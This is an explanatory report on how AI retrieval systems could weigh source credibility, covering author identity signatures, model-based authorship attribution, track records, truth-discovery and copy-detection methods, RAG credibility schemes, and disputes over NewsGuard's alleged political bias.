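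Publishers can still tell Google who wrote an article. Google's *Article (Article, NewsArticle, BlogPosting) structured data* asks them to give the author's name and a link to a page that identifies the person. This helps software tell apart two people with the same name, but it relies on sites not to invent an author or use someone else's name. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Not Yet Worried About Faking Author Details In Structured Data* points out that anyone can put anything in these fields, and that some sites already borrow well-known names.

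### Signatures and identifiers

Newer standards revive the idea of signing. C2PA, an industry coalition, maintains a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. According to its *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, the core standard now focuses on identifying the device or software that made the file. To identify people and organisations, the document recommends specifications from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG).

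The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* explains how an individual can use identity assertions by having a third party check evidence about them and sign the result. The evidence can be a government identity document, membership of an organisation, or control of a website, a social media account or a cryptocurrency wallet. If the hydrologist's post carried proof of a university job and of control over the newsletter's domain, a system could connect the two without guessing.

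Proof of an author's identity is only as reliable as its issuer. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that a valid signature shows only that it came from whoever controls the signing key. An attacker can set up as an issuer and vouch for any identity, so the initiative's software trusts an issuer only after a developer adds it to a list. A developer who wants to rate authors this way therefore has to rate issuers first. Even a trusted signature doesn't prove that the signer wrote the words. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* says a signature generally indicates that the signer authorised the work or took an active part in it, so a ghostwriter could have written it.

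Text is also harder to sign than a photograph. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three places to put the record: a web page's code, a block of comments, or invisible characters among the words. The invisible characters survive copying and pasting, but Constable and Hadley (2026) object in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* that using them this way breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines them. A record in the page's code would be enough for a newsletter, but it would be lost when someone copied only the words.

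Many researchers already have a permanent ID number from ORCID, a non-profit organisation, along with a public record of their jobs, grants and publications. Universities, funders and publishers can add "trust markers" to the entries they have confirmed. ORCID distinguishes confirming who a person is from judging whether the information attached to them is reliable. In its slides, ORCID describes a government identity check as "useful if you want to sue the researcher, but not for much else", and prefers evidence from a person's career.

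Much of that evidence is unconfirmed. SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) counted 12.9 million affiliations in ORCID's public data for 2024. Institutions supplied 316,085 (2.5%), and researchers entered almost all the rest themselves. Email addresses could help, because ORCID has verified an institutional email domain for about 2.9 million active records. Fewer than 5% of users make their addresses public, so ORCID now lets them show only the domain.

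A complete ORCID record could establish that the hydrologist exists and has published on drinking water. To establish that the newsletter is theirs, the record or a university page would have to link to it. A link from the newsletter to the record isn't enough, because an impostor could add one.

### Recognising a writer from the prose

Language models can sometimes identify who wrote an unsigned text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from the 2020 ICML machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

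Its success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing it had probably seen in training:

| Texts by | Share correctly attributed |
|---|---|
| ICML reviewers the model rated most familiar | 76% |
| ICML reviewers it rated unfamiliar | 0% |
| Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year | 69% |
| Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit users with none | 2% |
| Fiction writers with over 10,000 ratings on Goodreads | 100% |
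| Fiction writers with no Goodreads profile | 4% |

A retrieval system might use this ability to detect impersonation, by comparing the model's guess with the byline. Desai and colleagues did not test that use, and their results suggest that it would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 posts under familiar names are forgeries, and that the model names the stated author for 76% of the genuine posts and none of the forged ones. Its guess would then differ from the byline on all 10 forgeries and about 238 genuine posts, so only 4% of the mismatches would be forgeries. If the writer is unfamiliar to the model, a mismatch is almost no evidence of forgery.

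A confident guess that someone other than the named author wrote the text would be better evidence of forgery, because only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. But this test would catch only forgers whose own writing the model could recognize.

A match can mislead too, because a model that recognises a writer may also be able to imitate them. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, giving it only the username and the forum. The model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the account's owner for 45% of the 166 accounts that it both rated as familiar and had identified from real comments. The researchers didn't test whether human readers would be fooled.

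Identifying pseudonymous writers could do them severe harm. The anonymous writer who warned about the town's water might work for the utility, and could lose their job if a system worked out their name. Desai and colleagues also mention activists and survivors of abuse. Writers have little defence, since deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them. Rewriting Reddit comments with AI to disguise their style reduced Opus 5.5's success in attributing them only from 16.8% to 10.4%.

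Rating authors doesn't require identifying them. Minogue and Tucker point out that a signature can link a person's work without revealing their identity, and the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* includes anonymous social media personalities among the creators its work is meant to serve. A system could keep a track record for a pseudonym just as it could for a real name. A pseudonymous writer could get credit for having been right, but would have to disclose something about their qualifications to get credit for those.

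### How much a track record reveals

A short track record is a poor guide to accuracy, even if every check is correct. Suppose a system has ten checked claims from a writer who is right 80% of the time. The chance that at least nine of the ten are correct is

10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ = 0.268 + 0.107 ≈ 0.38

or about 38%. A writer who is right 90% of the time has a 74% chance of doing as well. If the two kinds of writer are equally common, about a third of the people with such a record are the less accurate kind. If the less accurate kind is four times as common, about two-thirds are.

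The error matters when sources conflict. Under the odds rule used earlier, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 9, while one that is right 80% of the time multiplies them by 4. A lucky run of ten claims could therefore more than double a writer's influence. With 100 checked claims, a writer who is right 80% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 90 or more correct, but few newsletter writers will have that many checked claims on any subject. Partial pooling reduces the damage from short records but can't replace the missing evidence.

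More checks don't help if they cover an unrepresentative set of claims. Fact-checkers have good reason to concentrate on statements that sound doubtful or are spreading widely. Suppose the hydrologist has made 200 factual claims, and 190 were correct. If a fact-checker examines ten suspicious ones and finds five errors, the hydrologist's recorded accuracy is 50%, although their true accuracy is 95%.

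Writers can also earn a good record by answering easy questions. Someone who only repeats official notices will have an excellent record as long as the notices are correct, but will also repeat their mistakes. Someone who writes only when a notice looks mistaken takes on harder questions and will probably make more errors, but adds information that the notice lacks. Rating both by the percentage of their claims that are correct favours the first writer. It would be fairer to compare them on questions both had answered, but most local subjects have hardly any such questions.

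### Expertise in one subject

An author's overall record can hide a weakness in the relevant subject. Suppose 90 of the hydrologist's 100 checked claims were correct, including 76 of 80 about river flow (95%) and 14 of 20 about drinking water (70%). The hydrologist's answer about the town's water should then multiply the odds by about 2.3 (0.7 / 0.3), rather than the 9 (0.9 / 0.1) that the overall record implies.

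Expertise is narrow because much of it is knowledge of particular facts and experience with particular mistakes. Years of modelling floods don't teach a hydrologist how benzene gets into plastic pipes after a fire, or how long to leave a sample standing before testing it. The hydrologist may know how to read a technical paper on the subject, which helps, but may not know which papers to look for. Wikipedia's exception for self-published experts reflects this by requiring earlier publications in the relevant field.

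Splitting an author's record by subject leaves fewer claims in each part. An author who got 14 out of 20 claims right could easily have scored ten percentage points higher or lower by luck. If the system splits "drinking water" into chemistry, plumbing and regulation, it may have only a handful of claims on each. Qualifications and past work can help supplement a short record, but then the system is relying on credentials, which models can give too much weight.

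### When the expert is wrong

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested how models respond to stated expertise. They gave 11 openly available models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Some questions came with an extra line stating that a person at one of four levels of expertise thought a particular answer was correct. The line gave no reasons. For one DeepSeek model, which got 54.3% of a set of medical questions right without help, accuracy changed as follows:

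| Person named in the extra line | Change when the person was right | Change when the person was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

A wrong answer from a physician reduced the model's accuracy to 18.7%, and the model was more confident in its answers than it had been without the extra line. Across the other models and subjects, wrong answers generally did more harm when they came from more senior people.

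Mammen and colleagues treat this deference as a vulnerability, but some of it is sensible. If the physician is right a share *q* of the time, the model gains on average when

38.1 × *q* > 35.6 × (1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.48

A real physician would probably be right more often than that on medical exam questions, so this model would be more accurate if it followed the physician's answers. The danger is that the model receives only a label, which doesn't establish whether the person is a physician or whether the question falls within their specialty.

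The experiment has three weaknesses. Several models scored higher when a student endorsed a wrong answer than when they saw the question alone. This suggests that adding any line changed how they answered, so comparing levels of expertise with each other is safer than comparing them with the question alone. The researchers also read the models' answer probabilities directly instead of letting them write out their reasoning, so the finding that reasoning models are just as susceptible doesn't show how those models behave after reasoning. Finally, the largest model had 32 billion parameters, and frontier models may respond differently.

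Schuster and colleagues found much weaker effects from academic titles, but they asked about facts such as a fictional person's date of birth, to which a doctorate is irrelevant. A physician's training is relevant to a medical question, so a label that describes the hydrologist's work on drinking water may affect a model much more than "Dr" would. Developers who add such labels should verify them first and state each specialty precisely enough that the model doesn't treat the person as an expert on other subjects.

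### Objections to scoring people

Author scores put newcomers at a disadvantage. Even a good first post has no record behind it, and if the system ranks it low, few people will read, cite or check it. Minogue and Tucker suggest making scores hard to raise and easy to lower, to discourage signers from endorsing bad work. That would also make newcomers wait longer for a good score. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, expected verified profiles to rank higher. In a passage that Traphagen quotes, he wrote that "the true cost of remaining anonymous, then, might be irrelevance".

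A developer could use author records only to raise documents' weights. This would avoid treating a missing record as a bad one, but raising one document's weight can still push a newcomer's document out of the few that the model reads.

Rating authors by credentials instead of track records tends to reward prestige. SCImago Lab found that institutions had confirmed 1.71% of ORCID affiliations in the top quarter of its rankings and 0.24% in the bottom quarter. The gap depends largely on whether a university has connected its systems to ORCID, which has little to do with a researcher's competence. A bonus for confirmed affiliations would therefore favour staff at highly ranked institutions partly because of their employers' administration. Prestige may indicate something about quality, but a score based mainly on it rates the institution rather than the person. It would also miss the experienced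 treatment-plant operator, who has no academic post.

Scoring named people has legal consequences that scoring websites often doesn't. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a score attached to an identifiable person is personal data, so that person can generally ask to see it and have inaccurate information corrected. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. Stricter rules apply to such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Ranking one post lower probably wouldn't have such an effect, but a low score in a widely used assistant could cost a newsletter writer much of their income.

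The EU's AI Act also bans some forms of social scoring, including scoring people on their behaviour and then treating them unfavourably in an unrelated context. A record of an author's accuracy on drinking water, used only for questions about drinking water, is unlikely to fall under that ban. A general trustworthiness score that drew on someone's personal life would be much harder to defend.

Rights of correction are a reason to prefer a score that can be broken down into individual claims. If the system keeps a list of the checked claims behind the hydrologist's score, the hydrologist can see which ones it counted as errors and dispute them one by one. A language model's impression of the hydrologist, formed during training, has no such list.

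## Can a system judge each claim instead of its source?

An author's credibility score depends on someone checking the author's claims, and a system that could check them itself might not need the score. But a retrieval system has no list of correct answers to check claims against, only sources that disagree.

Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) explains that these methods rate a source as reliable if it often provides true information, and treat a claim as probably true if reliable sources support it. Because each estimate depends on the other, the software starts with a guess, then alternates between updating the claims and updating the sources until the results settle. The survey gives the example of a search for the height of Mount Everest,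 which returned 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The most common figure was 29,035, but the accepted height at the time was 29,029, which Wikipedia gave. A simple vote would pick the wrong figure because it treats every page as equally reliable.

### Two rounds of the loop

Suppose a system has three sources on the town's water and four yes/no claims. The residents' blog doesn't mention the last one.

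| Claim | Hydrologist | Newspaper | Residents' blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire damaged plastic pipes | yes | yes | no |
| The pipes lost pressure during the fire | yes | no | yes |
| The utility took samples afterwards | yes | yes | no |
| The samples covered every district | no | yes | – |

Hwang and colleagues use a simple version of the loop. Every source starts with a weight of 1, so the first round is an ordinary vote. "Yes" wins on the first three claims, and the fourth is a tie. The system then scores each source by the share of its answers that matched the winners, which here leaves out the tie. On yes/no questions, the score becomes a weight by this formula:

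weight = 2 × score − 1

| Source | Score after round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Score after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | 3/3 | 1.00 | 4/4 |
| Newspaper | 2/3 | 0.33 | 2/4 |
| Residents' blog | 1/3 | −0.33 | 1/3 |

The blog's weight is negative because when a source is usually wrong on yes/no questions, its answer is evidence for the opposite one. In the second round, "yes" still wins on the first three claims. On the fourth, "no" beats "yes" by 1.00 to 0.33, which breaks the tie in the hydrologist's favour. A third round changes no answers, so the loop stops.

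The hydrologist earned a perfect score because one other source agreed on each of the first three claims, although nobody had inspected a pipe. If the newspaper and the blog had made the same mistakes, the loop would have treated those mistakes as true and lowered the hydrologist's score.

The result can also depend on technical choices. In Li and colleagues' example, two of three sources say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, but truth discovery correctly picks Hawaii because the third source does well on other politicians. Applied to the same data, with ties left out, Hwang and colleagues' formula favors Hawaii by 0.6 to 0.4. But their formula for questions with three possible answers (3 × score − 1) favors Kenya by 1.6 to 1.4. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) compares 12 methods and also finds that their results vary with the settings and the data.

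### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried the idea on more than two billion web pages. They used 16 extraction systems to turn the pages into 2.8 billion three-part facts, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A page's score is the average probability that its facts are true. The researchers could score the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites from which they believed they had correctly extracted at least five facts.

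An accurate page can look wrong if the software misreads it. For example, an extraction system may mistake a company for a country because "the president of" comes before its name. The team's earlier work found that such errors were far more common than errors on the pages. Their model therefore estimates separately whether a page actually makes a claim and whether the claim is true.

In their example, five extraction systems read eight pages and produce 12 readings that Obama is American and 12 that he is Kenyan, so a vote among the readings would tie. Three of the systems usually agree, so the model gives them more weight. It then classifies four pages as giving his nationality as American, two as Kenyan and two as not mentioning it. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, the probability that he is American is 99.5%. A language model that checks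 claims needs a similar safeguard, because it could otherwise count its own misreading as the writer's error.

Even this method sometimes has to judge a whole site, because about 74% of the pages supplied fewer than five facts, too few to score a page reliably. One version of the software first combines a page's facts with others of the same type from the same site, such as dates of birth, and then with the rest of the site's facts if necessary.

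The scores had almost no relation to PageRank across 2,000 randomly chosen websites. The researchers examined 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other 15 sites failed because their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site that listed its films' language as Hindi, and none failed because its facts were false. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

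This is good evidence that checking facts can find accurate sites that few people link to, but weaker evidence that the method would help a specialist newsletter. The software looked for types of fact already defined in Freebase, a public database, and for simplicity the model allowed only one correct answer to each question. The hydrologist's argument about how benzene gets into pipes might contain no facts of those types, and the post would then have no score.

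### The arithmetic of corroboration

Truth discovery relies on agreement, so it needs a way to decide how much agreement is worth. Under the odds rule, a source that is right 90% of the time counts for 9 on a yes/no question, and one that is right 60% of the time for 1.5. If several independent 60% sources all contradict one 90% source, the odds that they are right are

1.5 ^ (number of 60% sources) / 9

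| Independent 60% sources | Odds that they are right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 to 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.38 to 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.84 to 1 | 46% |
| 6 | 1.27 to 1 | 56% |
| 8 | 2.85 to 1 | 74% |

It takes six to prevail, and then only narrowly. Six copies of one source still have only a 14% chance.

Agreement between sources is much stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Dong and colleagues' model also multiplies each source's odds of being right by the number of possible wrong answers. With ten possible wrong answers, a 90% source has a weight of 10 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 90, and a 60% source has a weight of 10 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 15. Two 60% sources that give the same answer have a combined weight of 15 × 15 = 225, which outweighs the 90% source. Two people who independently misread a benzene result are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number. A system can therefore learn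 more by comparing figures, dates and names than by counting how many pages call the water safe.

### How software detects copying

False reports can spread widely when sources copy one another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) shows how copying distorts a vote among sources. In its example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy a third. A plain vote gets three of the five employers wrong, although one source has all of them right.

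Agreement alone doesn't prove copying, because accurate sources also agree. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence, as they are when two students hand in the same wrong answers. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, illustrate this with ten sources on the capitals of five US states. Two of the sources share four answers, three of them wrong, including Miami as the capital of Florida. With 50 possible wrong answers per state, each shared mistake is nearly 50 times as likely if one source copied the other as if both erred independently. The calculated chance that the two sources are independent is 0.004%. Another pair also shares four answers, but all are correct, and its chance of independence is 79%, barely below the starting assumption of 80%.

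Finding copiers and finding wrong answers each depend on the other, so the software adds copy detection to its loop. For the capital of New York State, three sources gave Albany, three gave New York City and three gave Buffalo. After one round, the software assigned New York City a probability of 84% and Albany 7%. After five rounds, it assigned Albany 94%.

A copier may still add something of its own, so Dong and colleagues keep its vote but weight it by the probability that the source reached its answer independently. Suppose six 60% sources agree, and each of the last five has a 50% chance of being independent. Together, the six count as 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 sources, which multiply the odds by 1.5^3.5, or about 4.1. That is no longer enough to outweigh the 90% source.

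This method can miss copying when a newspaper repeats a utility's accurate notices, because the two share no mistakes. Identical wording can reveal copying, but not if the reporter paraphrases. In the example of the town's water, the best clue is probably a phrase such as "the utility said", which a language model can detect, but someone who builds a synthetic consensus would leave that phrase out.

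Comparing every pair of sources is slow when there are many. Ten sources make 45 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. Li and colleagues made copy detection 100 to 1,000 times faster, but "Knowledge-Based Trust" still described copy detection across billions of pages as an unsolved problem. A retrieval system that fetches 20 documents has only 190 pairs to compare, but 20 pages about one town's water may have too few claims in common to reveal a pattern.

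### Checking claims in AI retrieval

Hwang and colleagues' system, RA-RAG, runs the loop before users ask anything. It writes test questions from the documents, then has a language model answer each question from one source at a time. It discards answers that the source doesn't support and groups those that mean the same thing. When a user asks a question, RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until it has found four sources with relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

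The researchers also tested RA-RAG's reliability estimates on claims by two politicians and posts by an account on X that shares breaking news. The system checked each claim against 20 results from Google News. The last column shows how often a system would be right if it gave every claim from that source the same verdict, whichever was more common:

| Source | True claims | RA-RAG's estimate | RA-RAG's verdicts correct | Same verdict every time |
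|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| Breaking-news account | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% | 73.8% |

RA-RAG did well on the politicians, whose claims had already attracted wide coverage. On the breaking-news account, it did less than six points better than calling every claim true, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to a lack of other sources on recent events. It also underestimated that account's reliability.

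*CrEst* describes a way to estimate credibility from the retrieved documents alone, without any past record. It assumes that sound documents resemble one another, and imagines an ideal true document that is close to most of them. For three documents A, B and C, where AB is the squared distance in meaning between A and B, the method estimates

A's distance from the truth = (AB + AC − BC) / 2

A's credibility is 1 divided by that distance. If AB is 0.4, AC is 0.5 and BC is 0.7, A's distance is 0.1, B's is 0.3 and C's is 0.4, so A is the most credible. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the method raised a small Mistral model's accuracy from 59.7% to 64.3%, but it lowered a Gemma model's accuracy from 26.6% to 22.6% on another set.

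The method rewards documents for being typical. Its designers acknowledge that it can favour bad documents when more than half of those retrieved are unreliable, and cite earlier research suggesting that this is rare. Even if it is rare on average, it may be common on questions that attract rumours. The method also rewards copying. If A and B are identical, AB is 0 and AC equals BC, so both are at distance 0 from the "truth" and their credibility is infinite. A newspaper story that closely followed the utility's notice would raise the score of both, while the hydrologist's post would look like an outlier.

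Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, compare individual sentences instead of whole documents. Their system treats each sentence as a claim and uses a language model to decide whether sentences from different passages support or contradict each other. It also searches for evidence against the leading claims. Each claim gets this score:

claim score = ln(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × domain trust + 0.3 × relevance

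Domain trust is 0.90 for Wikipedia, 0.80 for government and university sites, 0.70 for major news, 0.50 for other commercial sites and 0.20 for forums. Moving a claim from a forum to Wikipedia, the largest possible change in domain trust, adds 0.35 to its score. The first supporter adds 0.69 and the second 0.41, each more than that move adds, while the third adds only 0.29.

The formula requires a claim's support to come from different passages, but it doesn't check whether one passage copied another. Suppose the utility has a government web address, the newspaper repeats the utility's notice, and the hydrologist's Substack post has no support. If all three are equally relevant, the utility's claim scores 0.84 points higher than the hydrologist's. The newspaper's repetition accounts for 0.69 of those points, and domain trust accounts for the other 0.15.

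MIRAGE then removes claims that conflict with better-supported ones. If the remaining claims come from fewer than two domains, or nearly all the links between them are contradictions, it discards the search results and has the model answer from memory. Eletter and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini insert errors into retrieved passages. These are the average factuality scores, out of 100, for answers by the same model on four sets of questions:

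| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All sound | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 |

The result with half the passages altered is impressive, since MIRAGE almost matched its score on clean passages. The result with all of them altered mostly shows the benefit of ignoring bad evidence. MIRAGE rejected the search results for every question in that test, and the model scored 75.9 without search. A model can answer questions about a famous person's biography from memory, but not questions about last week's fire, which happened after it was trained.

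The test also made false claims easier to catch than they might be in practice. GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately, so nothing made the errors agree with one another. Eletter and colleagues warn that their system may treat a falsehood as trustworthy if several sources repeat it.

### Claims that nobody else has checked

An exclusive report has no corroboration by definition. In the Knowledge-Based Trust model, if only one source answers a question, the probability that its answer is true equals that source's accuracy, so checking the claim adds nothing to judging the source.

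Other designs handle exclusives worse. Leaving relevance aside, MIRAGE's formula gives an unsupported claim in a major newspaper 0.35 points, while a rumour on one forum that another forum repeats gets 0.79. RA-RAG instead gives a source full credit for an answer that no other source gives, because that answer wins the vote unopposed. A source could therefore improve its record by inventing stories that nobody else covers.

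This problem goes away for some claims over time, as other reporters confirm a story or fail to. The system can then correct the source's record, but it has already answered the user who asked about the water on the first day. Hwang and colleagues also point out that their scores need periodic updates, and that a reliable account can suddenly start publishing falsehoods if someone hacks it.

Many statements can't be checked, and software has trouble telling which. *RAVE* (Li and Zubiaga, 2025) presents a system that picks out verifiable claims. It found 85% of them in tweets about COVID-19 but only 53% in political speech, where speakers often leave out names and dates. It mistook a candidate's list of promises for factual claims and missed a factual claim in a sarcastic tweet about vaccines. Other statements, such as "The water is safe", are partly judgements. A system can check whether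 a benzene reading is below the legal limit, but not whether the limit is strict enough for a family with a newborn.

Agreement can also mislead when a false belief is popular. In an example from Yao and colleagues, lifestyle blogs say that drinking water with meals dilutes stomach juices enough to affect digestion, while Mayo Clinic says it causes no problems. If a search returned several blogs and one clinic, counting supporters could favour the blogs, even if each blogger had reached the conclusion independently. Relying on the most authoritative page alone worked better in their tests.

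Computing expense is a smaller obstacle. MIRAGE needed an average of 55 to 128 sentence comparisons per question, depending on the dataset, and ran them on a local model. Writing the answer with GPT-4o-mini cost less than a twentieth of a cent. Finding independent evidence about one town's pipes is much harder than comparing claims, and it is impossible if nobody has published any.

### Which evidence to trust

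Every method here still depends on a judgement about sources. RAVE ranks evidence partly by a domain score, which runs from 0.4 for unclassified sites to 1.0 for sites such as Wikipedia and Reuters. Eletter and colleagues graded MIRAGE's answers with a test that accepts a claim as supported only if the evidence comes from a high-trust source. Knowledge-Based Trust's average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054 when the researchers used Freebase to set each source's starting accuracy instead of giving every source the same value. Part of that gain may be because they also used Freebase to decide which answers were correct.

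A system that starts by giving every source an equal vote still assumes something about the sources, which is that they are equally reliable and independent. That assumption gives the most influence to whoever controls the most pages.

Claim checking does make the judgement narrower, and often easier. Suppose the hydrologist writes that the utility took no samples in the burnt district. To check this, a system needs the sampling record and has to decide whether to trust whoever kept it. It doesn't have to decide whether Substack, the newspaper or the hydrologist is generally credible. The utility's copy is useful but not neutral, so a copy from the laboratory or the state regulator would be better. If the record supports the claim, the system can accept it even if the hydrologist has no reputation and every institution in the search results disagrees. If nobody has published the record, the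 system has to fall back on what it knows about the hydrologist.

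## Are credibility ratings politically biased?

Every way of judging credibility relies at some point on someone deciding which sources or evidence to trust. In the United States, conservatives accuse NewsGuard of left-wing bias in making that decision, and a retrieval system that used biased ratings would pass the bias on to its users. But "biased" can mean that outlets on one side score lower, that the criteria favour one side, or that analysts apply fair criteria unevenly, and a critic could prove one of these without proving the others.

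### What each charge would need

A gap in scores is the easiest thing to establish. It requires comparing the average scores of two political groups of outlets, using a list chosen without regard to scores and political labels from someone other than the rater. A gap does not by itself show bias, because the lower-scoring outlets may be less accurate.

To show that the criteria favour one side, a critic would need to find a criterion that outlets on that side pass more often and that has little to do with accuracy. For example, giving points for a large staff would favour one side if its newsrooms were bigger but no more accurate.

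Uneven application of rating criteria is the hardest form of bias to show, because it requires comparing outlets that behaved alike. One test would be to have analysts rate articles without the publishers' names, then see whether their ratings change when they are shown the names.

Suppose a rule flags 80% of inaccurate articles and no accurate ones. If 30% of one side's articles and 10% of the other's are inaccurate, the rule flags 24% of the first side's articles and 8% of the second's. It flags the first side three times as often even though it treats both sides identically. It would be treating them unevenly only if it flagged different shares of their inaccurate articles, for example 80% of one side's and 50% of the other's.

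### The 25-point gap

The best-known figure comes from the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press. On the group's site NewsBusters, Vazquez (2023) reported in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* that NewsGuard rated liberal outlets 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. According to the Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*, the averages were 91 out of 100 for left-leaning outlets and 66 for right-leaning ones. The political labels came from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets by leaning.

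The group also argued that NewsGuard applies its standards unevenly. It pointed out that Politico, the *Washington Post* and *USA Today* kept perfect scores even though they had, in its view, tried to bury the story of Hunter Biden's laptop before the 2020 election. It added that a *USA Today* reporter had fabricated sources.

NewsGuard replied in its *Social Impact Report 2023* (2024) that the group had cherry-picked 60 of the nearly 10,000 sites NewsGuard had rated. It also said that conservative sites outnumber liberal ones among the highly partisan sites with passing scores. In later legal filings, it said that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than Daily Kos.

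Neither side's figures are strong evidence about whether the ratings are biased. Sixty sites are a small part of NewsGuard's list, but if they are the ones people read most, their scores matter more than those of thousands of obscure sites. NewsGuard's count of passing sites is hard to interpret without the number rated on each side. If 40 of 100 partisan conservative sites passed and 30 of 50 liberal ones did, more conservative sites would pass, but at a lower rate. Pairs of outlets show that a conservative outlet can outscore a liberal one, but conservative outlets could still score lower on average.

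Park and colleagues offer a better comparison because they checked the accuracy of individual articles, which the argument about averages does not do. NewsGuard rated NewsBusters itself as credible and the left-wing Bipartisan Report as not credible, although NewsBusters had a much larger share of inaccurate articles in the sample. If NewsGuard simply punished conservatives, it would have reversed those ratings. However, the sample covers only two outlets over ten days, which is too little to establish a general pattern.

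The political effect of a gap also depends on how a developer uses the scores. A rule that excluded only sites below NewsGuard's threshold of 60 would keep an outlet at the right-leaning average of 66. Multiplying similarity by the score would affect every outlet. An article with a similarity of 0.60 from an outlet scoring 91 would get 0.60 × 0.91 = 0.55, and an article from an outlet scoring 66 would need a similarity of 0.83 to match it.

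### *China Daily* and Newsmax

In June 2026, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, applied the charge of political bias to AI training in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*. It reported that NewsGuard, which has marketed its ratings to AI companies since 2023, gave the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* 44.5 points. The conservative American outlet Newsmax had 20, The Federalist 17.5 and One America News Network 22.5. The site argued that a model trained on these ratings would trust Chinese propaganda over many American sources.

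Almost all of the score difference between *China Daily* and Newsmax comes from the 22-point criterion on false content, which *China Daily* passed and Newsmax failed. Without those points, *China Daily* would have 22.5, only 2.5 more than Newsmax. With all-or-nothing scoring, a site that barely passes a criterion can score far higher than one that barely fails it.

Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Washington Free Beacon that Newsmax had published enough false or misleading claims to fail, but *China Daily* had not. He said NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if there is clear evidence against it, which he considered better than guessing. He conceded that China's control of information may prevent anyone from disproving some false claims.

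That concession is the strongest evidence in the article that a criterion can favour one side, although the side here is a government that suppresses evidence, not an American party. When a state keeps reporters out of Xinjiang, its newspaper's false claims are harder to detect. Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative legal group America First Legal, suggested not rating Chinese outlets at all. For a retrieval system, a missing score would be less misleading than 44.5, as long as the software didn't treat it as an average score.

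The Free Beacon itself lost 12.5 of its 20 missing points under another criterion. NewsGuard said the site does not disclose its conservative perspective and therefore mishandles the difference between news and opinion. It lost the other 7.5 points because it disclosed its ownership on its terms of service page, which NewsGuard did not consider user-friendly. Neither penalty concerns a false statement. Readers may reasonably want to know an outlet's perspective, but a developer who wants to measure accuracy could leave out both criteria, which would give the Free Beacon a perfect score. To show that the disclosure rule favours the left, a critic would still need to find liberal outlets that keep the points without disclosing their perspective.

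The article's other evidence is less direct. It reports that 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, while six gave to Republicans. These donations are a reason to check whether NewsGuard applies its criteria unevenly, but they don't show that it does. The Free Beacon also found what it considered an error in its own entry, where NewsGuard had called a story about voter registration and medical software false. After being shown web pages that supported the story, Skibinski removed the example, which had not affected the score, but did not accept that NewsGuard had been wrong. One disputed entry is weak evidence of political bias unless such errors are more common for one side.

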